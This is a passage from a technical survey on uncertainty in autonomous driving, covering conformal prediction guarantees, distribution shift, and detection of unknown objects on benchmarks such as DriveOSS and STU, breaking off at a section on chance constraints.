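This circle is the same size by day and at dusk. To vary its size, engineers can divide each error by the standard deviation the network reported for that case. If the 191st smallest ratio is 2, a pedestrian with a reported standard deviation of 0.4 m gets a radius of 0.8 m, and one with 1 m gets 2 m. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds for any such score, even random noise. However, a bad score gives useless regions.

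The proof assumes only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. But 200 video frames of one pedestrian are not exchangeable with a frame of a different pedestrian, so engineers should count each encounter as one case.

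If the new case is exchangeable with the $n$ recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ errors. It lies within the circle exactly when its rank is at most $k$. Leaving aside ties, which can only help, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{true position in region}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the example, it is 191/201, or 95.02%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the general version from the same assumption. The argument does not depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution.

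The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with the one set engineers have can fall above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* drew 1,000 different calibration sets from nuScenes for predictions of vehicle positions six seconds ahead. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets reached 90%. For at least about 89% of them to reach it, the average radius of the prediction regions had to increase from 24.0 m to between 24.8 and 26.8 m.

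The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time. On a street with 20 pedestrians, 95% coverage leaves one person outside their circle on average. Engineers can make the guarantee apply to all the pedestrians in a scene together by using the largest error in each recorded scene as that scene's score, but this makes the circles larger.

### What 95% coverage can hide

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pedestrian encounters involve wheelchair users, and the prediction regions miss all 100. If the regions also miss 4% of the other 9,900, they miss 496 in total. Average coverage is then slightly above 95%, even though coverage for wheelchair users is zero.

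If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the cases, a guarantee with an overall miss rate of $\alpha$ only limits the group's miss rate to $\alpha/\pi$. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of cases and $\alpha$ is 5%, this limit is 500%, which has no effect because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1% would limit the miss rate for wheelchair users to 10%, but that takes at least 999 calibration cases, about ten of which would involve wheelchair users. Calibrating on wheelchair users alone gives the same limit with nine cases, so lowering $\alpha$ doesn't reduce the number of wheelchair-user cases needed.

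A test of average coverage can't show whether the misses are concentrated in one kind of manoeuvre. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, conformal prediction brought coverage close to its 95% target, but the misses could still all have come from one kind of manoeuvre. Coverage of at least 95% for every possible input would prevent this, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee it in general.

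### A miss rate of one in a million

The rank $k$ cannot exceed $n$, because there are only $n$ errors to rank. A finite region therefore requires $\alpha \ge 1/(n+1)$, which means at least 19 cases for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer cases, the only region that satisfies the guarantee is infinite.

With 999,999 cases, the radius is the largest recorded error, and the miss rate is one in a million only when averaged over calibration sets. To be 95% confident that one particular region misses less often than that, engineers need about three million cases, the same number the rule of three gives.

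Conformal prediction, like counting crashes, is limited by the shortage of data on rare events. A fleet that meets a pedestrian every kilometre could record a million cases within a million kilometres, but if it meets a road worker directing traffic once every 10,000 km, it would have to drive 10 billion km to record as many.

In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest errors and extend it beyond the data, as engineers do with near misses. This gives a finite region from fewer cases, but the result depends on the fitted tail having the right shape. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the region's radius. For a total miss rate of one in a million, they would allot about half the permitted error to the interval, so it could be wrong only about once in two million times, which nobody could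 verify without even more data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic, meaning the proof applies only as the calibration set grows without limit. Pasche and colleagues tested the method on river flooding, not driving.

### Calibrating each scenario separately

Engineers can apply the four steps separately to each group of scenes, such as intersections or lane changes, so that each group has its own guarantee. They must define the groups in advance and collect enough cases from each. The vehicle must also identify which group a scene belongs to before the scene unfolds.

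Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this for four kinds of scenario in nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They used GameFormer, a network that predicts several possible paths for each vehicle over eight seconds. They measured errors along the road and across it, and used a *copula*, a model of how errors at different moments depend on each other, to cover a whole path at once. The areas below are averages over time steps and predicted paths:

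| Scenario | Coverage, 90% target | Area | Coverage, 95% target | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |
| "Roundabout" | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |

The "roundabout" group consists of scenes in pick-up and drop-off areas. At intersections, a 95% region is on average as large as a circle with a radius of 20 m. This size reflects the network's uncertainty, but such a region would cover much of the intersection. Shu and colleagues therefore also estimated how long each prediction stays usable, using an 80% target and a risk threshold they chose. The estimate was 3.9 seconds in normal driving and 1.1 seconds at intersections.

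Coverage is easier to achieve than the figures suggest, because a case counts as covered if any one of the predicted paths fits. Which path will fit isn't known in advance, so a planner has to avoid the regions around all of them. Even with this lenient criterion, coverage for lane changes fell slightly short of both targets. This may be because the calibration uses the closest predicted path separately for each direction and moment, while the test requires a single path to fit throughout. In one intersection scene, a vehicle turned left while every predicted path showed a lane change to the right.

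Fu and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, predicted which objects would become dangerous and when. Their prediction, called a *risk tube*, is a set of objects with a time interval for each, covering about the next two seconds. They created about 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used 80% for training, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing. A classifier sorted each object into one of four categories: interaction, collision, obstacle or occlusion (a hazard hidden from view). They calibrated each category separately.

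In scenarios with one risk, the tubes covered the full dangerous interval for 85.1% of the risky objects, compared with 66.7% for a fixed threshold. In scenarios with several risks, the figures were 82.7% and 62.5%. When the system had to detect objects itself instead of receiving their true positions from the simulator, the tubes' coverage fell by 7.1 percentage points to about 78% with one risk, and by 10.4 points to about 72% with several. Of the four categories, occlusion had the lowest coverage.

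These results show that the tubes work better than a fixed threshold, but they don't test the guarantee, because Fu and Chen give no numerical target. The calibration also treats each of the eight time steps separately, while the coverage figure measures whether the whole dangerous interval is covered. If the guarantee were 95% at each step, it could be as low as 60% for all eight together. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's test of its components gives a different figure, 85.7%, for what appears to be the same system in the scenarios with several risks.

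Separate calibration also fails if the vehicle can't tell the groups apart. Engineers could then use the largest region that any group needs. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on a classification task with 26 groups whose proportions changed. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target for some mixtures, while the worst-group version always met it but produced sets far larger than necessary. Neither approach guarantees coverage for a group missing from the calibration data.

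### New places and manoeuvres

When a vehicle moves to a new city, the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a network trained on four pedestrian scenes predicted movements in a fifth. Coverage averaged 90.9% against a 90% target. Calibration used half of the test data from the fifth scene, so the result shows that local data can correct a predictor trained elsewhere, but not that coverage would hold in a new city before such data is available.

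The same paper calibrated its prediction regions on slow vehicles and tested them on fast ones, where coverage rose to 99.8%. It concludes that coverage never falls below the target under such a change. That conclusion is too strong, because the fast vehicles happened to be easier to predict. In the nuScenes test in *A Unified Perspective*, coverage fell instead, and regions calibrated on straight driving missed about a third of the turns. The paper that tested fast vehicles also claims that the guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions, although exchangeable cases always share the same distribution.

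If engineers know how the mix of situations will change, they can weight the calibration cases to match. Pasche and colleagues trace this method to 2019 work by Tibshirani and others. Suppose turning vehicles make up 10% of the calibration data and 30% of traffic in the new city. Each turning case then gets a weight of 3, and each other case a weight of $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. Importance sampling uses the same ratios. The correction assumes that turning vehicles behave the same way in both cities and that the ratios are right. If the calibration data contain no turning vehicles, weighting cannot account for them.

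Another repair enlarges every region by a margin that allows for an assumed maximum shift. In the nuScenes test, adding 8 m to the radius raised coverage of turning vehicles from 67% to 92%, and a more cautious version reached 97% with a radius of 37 m instead of 20 m. *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans safe paths with a similar limit on the shift. The guarantee holds only while the real shift stays within the limit, and nobody can measure the limit needed for a manoeuvre absent from the data. *A Unified Perspective* also tested photographs with increasingly strong noise. The standard method's coverage fell from 87% to 50%, and a fixed margin could not compensate for the strongest noise.

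### Adapting during the drive

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know the shift. The vehicle widens its regions after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. It does this by changing the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses for prediction $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the region becomes infinite, so it cannot miss.

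Adding up all the updates over $T$ predictions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Since $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$, a vehicle that starts at 5% misses at most 5.6% of its first 1,000 predictions. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even if they are not exchangeable, as long as the vehicle later gets feedback on whether each prediction was right.

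But the guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the next scene. If every twentieth object is unusual, the vehicle can miss every unusual object and still meet the bound, because the region shrinks back to its earlier size over the 19 ordinary objects in between. Widening the region after a miss also comes too late if the miss caused a crash.

### A vehicle that changes its own data

If engineers calibrate prediction regions on pedestrians recorded around a vehicle that ignores uncertainty, using those regions can change how pedestrians behave. The vehicle now slows down earlier, so pedestrians step into the road more often. Their behaviour no longer matches the calibration data, even though the city and the people are the same.

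Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect in simulations of vehicles that react to one another. With two vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 15%, regions calibrated once missed only 0.3% of positions and were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using such regions, and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the regions missed 40.4% of positions.

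Their fix is to calibrate, drive with the new regions, record what happens and calibrate again. After four rounds with three vehicles, the miss rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each time. Without retraining, however, the regions began to change again in later rounds. They prove that the process settles if each change in the regions causes a smaller change in the next calibration. This requires the planner to respond smoothly, an assumption that is least safe when a car must either go or give way at a junction, because it may switch abruptly between the two. On real roads, every round would also require new driving with the latest planner.

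### Open-class events

If an unfamiliar kind of object was already on the road during calibration, exchangeability can still hold, but the object makes up such a small share of cases that the guarantee can be met even if the vehicle misses it every time. If the kind first appears after calibration, as electric scooters once did, exchangeability fails. The proof requires that the new case could equally well have been any of the recorded ones, which is impossible for an object that was not yet on the road.

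In classification, a prediction set drawn from "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" cannot contain the right label for a deer. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) therefore tests whether the next object belongs to a class that is absent from the data. The simplest version of the test uses the number of classes seen exactly once, as Good-Turing estimation does. The prediction can then allow for a new class, but the method still assumes that new classes appear as often as they did during calibration, and it does not predict how the deer will move.

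All these methods also start from a detected object, so they produce no region for an overturned trailer if the perception system treats it as background.

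## Detecting objects and situations of unknown class

Perception software that must choose from a fixed list of classes will give an unknown object a wrong label. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a lidar network labeling an armchair in the road as road surface, which leaves the vehicle no reason to brake. Researchers have therefore built detectors to flag anything unfamiliar. The best ones score most unknown objects as more unfamiliar than ordinary ones, but they also flag a lot of harmless road and miss many unknown objects.

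The work covers three tasks. In *anomaly segmentation*, the software scores every camera pixel or lidar point by how unlikely it is to belong to a known class. *Open-set segmentation* also labels each pixel or point, either with a known class such as "road" or "car" or as "unknown". *OOD detection* gives a single score to a whole scene or planner input. A chair in the lane falls under the first two tasks, but a traffic break falls under the third because every pixel in the image belongs to a known class, such as police car or road.

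### Scores from a classifier's output

The detectors that need the least computation reuse the output of an ordinary classifier. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for four common scores, where $z_c$ is the raw score for class $c$ and $p_c$ is its softmax probability. The table applies them to made-up raw scores for car, pedestrian and cyclist. A higher value is stronger evidence that the object belongs to an unknown class.

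| Score | Formula | Car (12, 2, 1) | Deer (6, 2, 1) | Deer (−4, −8, −9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_c p_c$ | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Entropy, in bits | $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$ | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_c z_c$ | −12 | −6 | 4 |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$ | −12.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |

The first two scores are calculated after the softmax, so they can't distinguish the two deer. Maximum logit and energy can, but energy can make an object look familiar even when the network favors no class. If the raw scores are 6, 6 and 6, all three classes get the same probability and entropy is at its maximum of 1.58 bits, yet the energy of −7.1 makes the object look more familiar than the first deer. The best score therefore depends on how a particular network responds to unfamiliar objects.

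*Rejected by all* (RbA) suits networks that score each class separately. Its simplified form is $-\sum_c s_c$, where $s_c$ is the support for class $c$, between 0 and 1, and the supports don't have to add up to one. A clearly recognizable car gets a value of about −1, while an object with almost no support for any class gets about 0, the highest possible value.

### Feature distances and artificial outliers

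Feature-based methods use an input's distance from the training data as an anomaly score, and have the same weakness as the distance-aware methods in the section on model uncertainty. The *Mahalanobis distance* from an input's features $\phi$ to a class with average features $\mu_c$ is

$$d_c = \sqrt{(\phi-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi-\mu_c)}$$

where the covariance $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. If cars usually vary by two units in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a deviation of one unit is ordinary in the first direction and extreme in the second. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class.

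*Outlier exposure* trains the network on artificial unknown objects. In the usual method, described by Yan and Elger (2026) in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, researchers cut objects out of general photo collections, paste them into street scenes and train the network to be uncertain about them. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) object in *LARAD* that this teaches the network to detect odd textures. It may then ignore a rubbish bin in the lane, because bins are familiar roadside objects.

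A third family of methods reconstructs the scene from what the network has learned and flags the parts that don't match the original. Yan and Elger consider most of these methods too slow for real-time use.

### Results on DriveOSS

DriveOSS is a test collection of 12,661 lidar frames from 52 real driving scenes, with matching images from six cameras. The scenes include clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather, as well as night. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes, and researchers train models on some of these. The other 33, recorded in different places, also contain unknown objects, such as cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks, shopping carts and fallen signs. The team placed some of these objects and came across others during normal driving.

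Yan and colleagues report several measures for each detector. AUROC is the chance that a random unknown point scores higher than a random ordinary one. *FPR@95* is the share of ordinary points that the detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. *Average precision* (AP) is the share of flagged points that are really unknown, averaged over settings from strict to loose. The overlap is the number of correctly flagged points divided by the number of all points that are flagged, unknown or both. These are some of the results on the test scenes:

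| Network and score | AUROC | FPR@95 | AP | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO (feature-based) | 91.7% | 32.7% | 4.4% | 1.07% |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.8% | 45.9% | 3.5% | 0.51% |
| LCPS-lidar, entropy | 79.8% | 47.0% | 1.4% | 0.61% |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.9% | 100% | 12.6% | 0.32% |
| P3Former, maximum softmax | 26.4% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.28% |

LIDO can have an AUROC of 91.7% and an overlap of only 1.07% because unknown points are so rare. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of unknown points. One detector in the benchmark is nearly random, with an AUROC close to 50%, and its average precision is 0.37%, so about 370 of every 100,000 scored points are probably unknown. When LIDO is set to catch 95% of these, it finds about 350, but it also flags 32.7% of the 99,630 ordinary points, or about 32,500. The overlap is therefore roughly 350 divided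 by 32,900, or 1.07%, which matches the published figure. To reach an overlap of 50%, LIDO would have to flag only about 0.33% of ordinary points, a hundredth of its present rate.

AUROC hides this problem because it compares one unknown point with one ordinary point, as if the two were equally common. It also averages over all detection thresholds, whereas FPR@95 depends on the unknown points that are hardest to detect. Mask4Former3D shows the difference most clearly. It has the highest average precision in the benchmark, so its highest scores tend to fall on unknown objects, but its FPR@95 is 100%. This is probably because at least 5% of the unknown points get the lowest scores, so detecting 95% of unknown points requires flagging every point. P3Former with maximum softmax does worse than guessing because the network is usually more confident about unknown objects than about ordinary ones.

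The false alarms also worsen recognition of familiar objects, because every point flagged as unknown in the open-set task loses its ordinary label. This lowers LIDO's average overlap for the 19 known classes from 41% to 23%. Overlap falls from 68% to 39% for cars and from 70% to 0.2% for traffic signs, so a planner using this output would miss almost every sign.

These results mostly reflect performance in clear weather, which accounts for 77% of the unknown points in the test scenes. Snowy scenes account for under 8%, so a detector could miss every unknown object in snow and still detect 92% of all unknown points.

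Adding camera images did not reliably help. Images raised Mask4Former3D's average overlap on known classes from 35% to 48% in ordinary scenes. But in the scenes with unknown objects, this overlap fell from 31% to 28%, and AUROC fell for all five anomaly scores, by as much as 23.5 points. For LCPS, images raised the AUROC of maximum logit from 46% to 75% but slightly lowered that of maximum softmax and entropy. Yan and colleagues suggest that features optimised for telling known classes apart don't necessarily separate them from unknown objects, and that images make a network more sensitive to changes in appearance.

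The cameras could also add little in this experiment because the combined networks used only the front one. The lidar covers 360 degrees, so most lidar points had no matching image. Whether using all six cameras would help remains untested.

### Results on STU and the camera benchmarks

An older lidar collection shows how much artificial outliers can improve these figures. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, such as buckets, chairs and a surfboard. Li and colleagues reached much better results on it than the original baselines by training on artificial lumps in the road:

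1. Choose a random patch of road in a lidar scan.
2. Generate a smooth random height pattern over it, using Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics.
3. Raise the points where the pattern is highest.
4. Keep the largest connected lump and label it as unknown.

They also added a small network module that adjusts the anomaly score, because road and buildings supply far more points than, say, bicycles. On the test sequences, they report:

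| Method | FPR@95 | AP | Unknown objects found | Reported objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26% | about 1% |
| Deep ensemble | 58.1% | 5.2% | 17% | about 8% |
| Li and colleagues | 3.3% | 61.3% | 26% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published recall and recognition scores. It shows that the new method finds no more objects than maximum logit does, but makes far fewer false reports. The method misses about three-quarters of the objects even though its FPR@95 for points is only 3.3%. A chair close to the vehicle can return hundreds of points and a distant bucket only a handful, so a detector can catch most unknown points while missing most unknown objects. The method found 51% of the objects in the validation sequences, but the researchers also used those sequences to compare versions of it, so that figure was a poor guide to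 its performance on new sequences.

Li and colleagues describe their average precision as more than ten times the previous best. This is true of the baselines in their tables, but those omit *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an earlier method also tested on STU. Most of the gain seems to come from the lumps. Average precision on the validation sequences was 2% with only unlabelled objects from the original data as outliers, 67% with only lumps, and 74% with the full method. The 3.3% on STU is not comparable with LIDO's 32.7% on DriveOSS, where no method trained on outliers.

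Camera benchmarks report much lower false-alarm rates, but the results vary widely between collections. Mu and colleagues list these values of FPR@95 for their own method, LARAD, and for another recent one, PixOOD:

| Benchmark | LARAD | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 2.51% | 54.33% |
| RoadAnomaly | 3.96% | 4.30% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 11.58% | 0.54% |

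PixOOD is about 20 times better than LARAD on one collection and about 20 times worse on another. Mu and colleagues attribute their weak result on Lost & Found to its very small, isolated obstacles, because their method relies on the layout of the surroundings. Some collections are also tiny, such as RoadAnomaly, which has 60 images.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the test. Mu and colleagues list an FPR@95 of 6.3% for RbA on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, measured 94.4% for it on video frames from the same original dataset. They selected different frames and adapted or retrained the methods they compared, so either change could explain the gap. Of their own detectors, the one with the lowest FPR@95 (6.2%) scored 15% on a measure that counts whole objects, while maximum logit scored 44%. A developer who chose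 a detector by its pixel results could therefore get one that is worse at finding objects.

### How rare anomalies make most alarms false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of frames that contain an anomaly and flags 1% of ordinary frames. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it raises about 360 false alarms an hour. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{anomaly}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

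where $\pi$ is the share of frames with an anomaly, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. If one frame in 100,000 contains an anomaly, this is $0.0000095/0.0100094$, or about one in 1,050. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one ordinary frame in 105,000, or roughly one every three hours. Even 360 false alarms an hour may be tolerable if each one only saves a recording, but not if each one applies the brakes.

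A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame is also much stricter than 1% per pixel. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel image, even the lowest rate in the camera table, 0.07%, means about 1,450 wrongly flagged pixels. To get a usable alarm, developers have to group flagged pixels and ignore small groups, but this also removes small or distant objects.

Requiring several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If alarms were independent from frame to frame, three false alarms in a row would begin at one frame in a million, or about once in 28 hours, while a real anomaly would have an 86% chance of triggering alarms in any given three consecutive frames. But false alarms persist when something harmless, such as an unusual shop front, stays in view. If half of the 360 flagged frames belong to runs that last a full second, 18 persistent false alarms an hour remain. Real alarms can also be interrupted, which would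 reset the count. Rai and colleagues found that detectors that treat each frame separately often flag an obstacle in one frame and lose it in the next.

### Unfamiliar scenes and planner inputs

A detector for planner inputs estimates whether the planner has been trained on situations like the present one. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents one for planners that first compress the map and the surrounding traffic into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to transform a simple known distribution into the distribution of these lists in familiar traffic. Running the transformation backwards for a new scene gives its probability density, and a low density suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. The detector combines this density with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

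They tested it with four planners on nuPlan, which sorts driving into 73 types of scenario. The more frequent half of the types, with 95% of the data, counted as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The average AUROC was 82% to 85%, depending on the simulation mode, compared with about 76% for the best earlier method. When Wang and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of familiar scenes, it also accepted 55% to 61% of the unfamiliar ones. (They call this figure FPR95 as well, but it measures missed unfamiliar scenes, so it isn't comparable with the false-alarm rates above.)

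The detector therefore catches about two unfamiliar scenes in five and flags one familiar scene in 20. All the unfamiliar scenes belong to types that nuPlan's labellers had already named, such as driving through a drop-off area. These scenes are tail events, so the test provides little evidence about open-class events such as a first traffic break.

Familiarity also does not determine whether a scene is safe. In one example, a planner that had trained on left turns through dense traffic still planned a path that ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second check that estimates the risk of a collision or of leaving the road. Together, the two checks caught 90.5% of the scenes that the researchers classify as potentially unsafe. That class includes every unfamiliar scene, even those where the planner drove without a violation, and the researchers give no matching false-alarm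 rate.

### Detecting obstacles by their shape

A vehicle can avoid an object without classifying it. The simplest class-free method for lidar estimates the ground surface, removes the points that belong to it, and groups the remaining points into clusters. It treats every cluster large enough to matter as an obstacle, whether or not a classifier can identify it.

Small objects are the main weakness. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings, give noisy results and miss many smaller objects. A 20 cm tolerance for bumps and slopes removes a brick along with the ground, while a 3 cm tolerance produces false obstacles on an uneven road.

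The spacing of the laser beams also limits detection. The lidar in DriveOSS spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 31 cm apart vertically at 50 m. At that distance, an object 15 cm high has only about an even chance of being hit by a beam in a given frame. At 12 m, two beams hit it. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 48 m to stop, so braking alone is far too late by the time its lidar returns a clear shape.

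*Occupancy prediction* extends the idea to the whole space around the vehicle. The software divides the space into small cells, and a network uses several sensors, and often several frames, to estimate whether each cell is free or occupied. The network can mark a cell as occupied without assigning it a class. But it learns from recorded scenes, so it may mark an unusual object as free space. DriveOSS doesn't yet test this approach, although Yan and colleagues plan to add it.

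Li and colleagues' method falls between this approach and anomaly scoring. Their network was trained on raised lumps of road, so it largely learned to detect things that stick up from the surface. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as this approach, since most of the objects it missed are probably small or far away.

Shape alone also doesn't show whether an obstacle matters. A plastic bag and a concrete block can have similar outlines. Spray from a truck can return laser light without being solid, while a missing manhole cover leaves a dangerous hole with nothing sticking up above the road. A vehicle can detect every cone and car in a traffic break without recognizing that it should stay behind the police car.

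### Judging familiar objects in strange places

Recognising that situation requires some knowledge of what objects mean and where they belong. *Vision-language models* learn from images paired with text, so engineers can query them about things that are not labelled in any driving dataset. CLIP, one of the best known, learned from 400 million such pairs and measures how well an image matches a written phrase.

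Yan and Elger use CLIP to check holes in the area that a segmentation network labels as road. Their software fills in the area's outline and treats any hole inside it as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares each hole with 19 phrases for known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road", and optionally with phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". The software marks the hole as an anomaly unless a known class matches with a confidence above 80%. Yan and Elger report that, without retraining, their method achieved the highest average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found among the methods they compared.

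This check is designed to remove familiar objects, so it might match a traffic sign lying flat in the lane to "traffic sign" and discard the alarm, even though a vehicle must avoid the sign. Phrases about unusual scenes may help, but CLIP receives each hole as a small cropped image that shows little of the surroundings.

Mu and colleagues address misplaced objects without a language model. They take background objects from Cityscapes images, place them on the road in the same dataset and have people remove implausible results. The resulting training set of more than 6,000 images contains objects with familiar textures in places they don't belong. Adding these images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. This modest gain is weak evidence that the method helps detect misplaced objects, because RoadAnomaly consists largely of animals, rocks and debris.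 The method still produces false alarms, for instance on a carriage and distant mountains, both absent from its training scenes.

The method is relatively fast, at 73 milliseconds per image. Mu and colleagues list 277 milliseconds for a method that passes suspected anomalies to a second large model, though on different hardware. A car at 100 km/h travels 2 m in 73 milliseconds and almost 8 m in 277 milliseconds. Mu and colleagues also argue, but don't test, that vision-language models lack an explicit way to represent spatial relations and so struggle to judge whether an object fits its surroundings. Neither study includes scenes such as a diagonal row of cones with a police car on the wrong side, so it is unclear how well either approach would handle them.

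### What a detector can learn about unknown classes

Better networks may not solve the general problem of detecting unknown classes. In 2022, Fang and co-authors proved that under certain conditions no algorithm can learn to do this reliably. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory using the framework of *probably approximately correct* learning. In this framework, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every distribution that might apply. For open-class events, this includes every distribution of unknown objects.

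Suppose a detector's training data contain no three-wheeled vehicles. In one city, these vehicles are small delivery vans that labellers would call cars, while in another they are street-cleaning robots that belong to no known class. The training data are the same for both cities, so any training algorithm produces the same detector for both, and that detector is wrong in one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. And if an unknown object produces exactly the same measurements as a known one, no score calculated from those measurements can distinguish them.

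The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, *non-uniform* learnability, in which the amount of data required may depend on the case. This is encouraging for research, but less useful to a developer who needs a guarantee before release, because nobody knows in advance which case a vehicle will meet or how much data that case requires.

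In practice, detectors rely on assumptions about unknown objects. Methods that use artificial lumps depend on unknown objects rising from the road, and methods that use pasted objects depend on them looking out of place. Engineers can test these assumptions only on objects they have, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

### Who decides what counts as unknown

Benchmark results depend on how people chose and labelled the objects. Nekrasov and colleagues selected objects outside the labelled classes of two existing datasets, and staged 68 of their 70 sequences. Two people watched for traffic on a quiet road, a third put out the objects, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. The collection therefore contains objects that a research team could think of, carry and safely leave in a road. It excludes collisions and unexpected behaviour by other drivers.

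They also score only objects within 50 m that return more than five lidar points. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it leaves out distant and barely visible objects, which a vehicle at highway speed needs to detect early.

In DriveOSS, an object outside the 19 known classes counts as unknown only if it is on or right beside the drivable surface. A bin at the kerb is therefore an anomaly, but the scoring ignores a bin at the far side of the pavement. A detector that flags the second bin loses no points, although it would raise an alarm in a real vehicle. STU similarly ignores parking meters, utility boxes and lamps. Published false-alarm rates may therefore be too low for ordinary streets, where such objects are common.

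Researchers also disagree about how to treat familiar objects in benchmarks. Rai and colleagues count traffic cones and dustbins on the road as obstacles. Nekrasov and colleagues object to using cones as anomalies, because cones may also appear in the training data. Both positions are reasonable, since the first is about detecting obstacles and the second is about detecting novelty, but a detector can do well at one and badly at the other.

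Large pretrained models make "unknown" harder to define. LARAD builds on a network trained on a huge collection of general images, which almost certainly included chairs, dogs and suitcases. These objects count as unknown only because the driving dataset has no label for them. Part of the strong performance on camera benchmarks may come from this earlier exposure. If so, that part would not carry over to objects that are also absent from the general images.

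## Using uncertainty to choose a driving action

After the software flags an unfamiliar object, the planner has to decide whether to keep going, slow down or stop. A vehicle that braked for every doubtful object would be impractical and would risk being hit by other cars. Researchers have proposed several rules for balancing caution against progress. These rules can make a vehicle more careful about hazards that its software identifies as possible, but they can't correct an incorrect probability.

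### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* requires a planned path to avoid a collision with at least a stated probability. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, write it as

$$\Pr\left(\inf_t \text{dist}\bigl(\tau(t), O_q\bigr) > 0\right) \ge \eta$$

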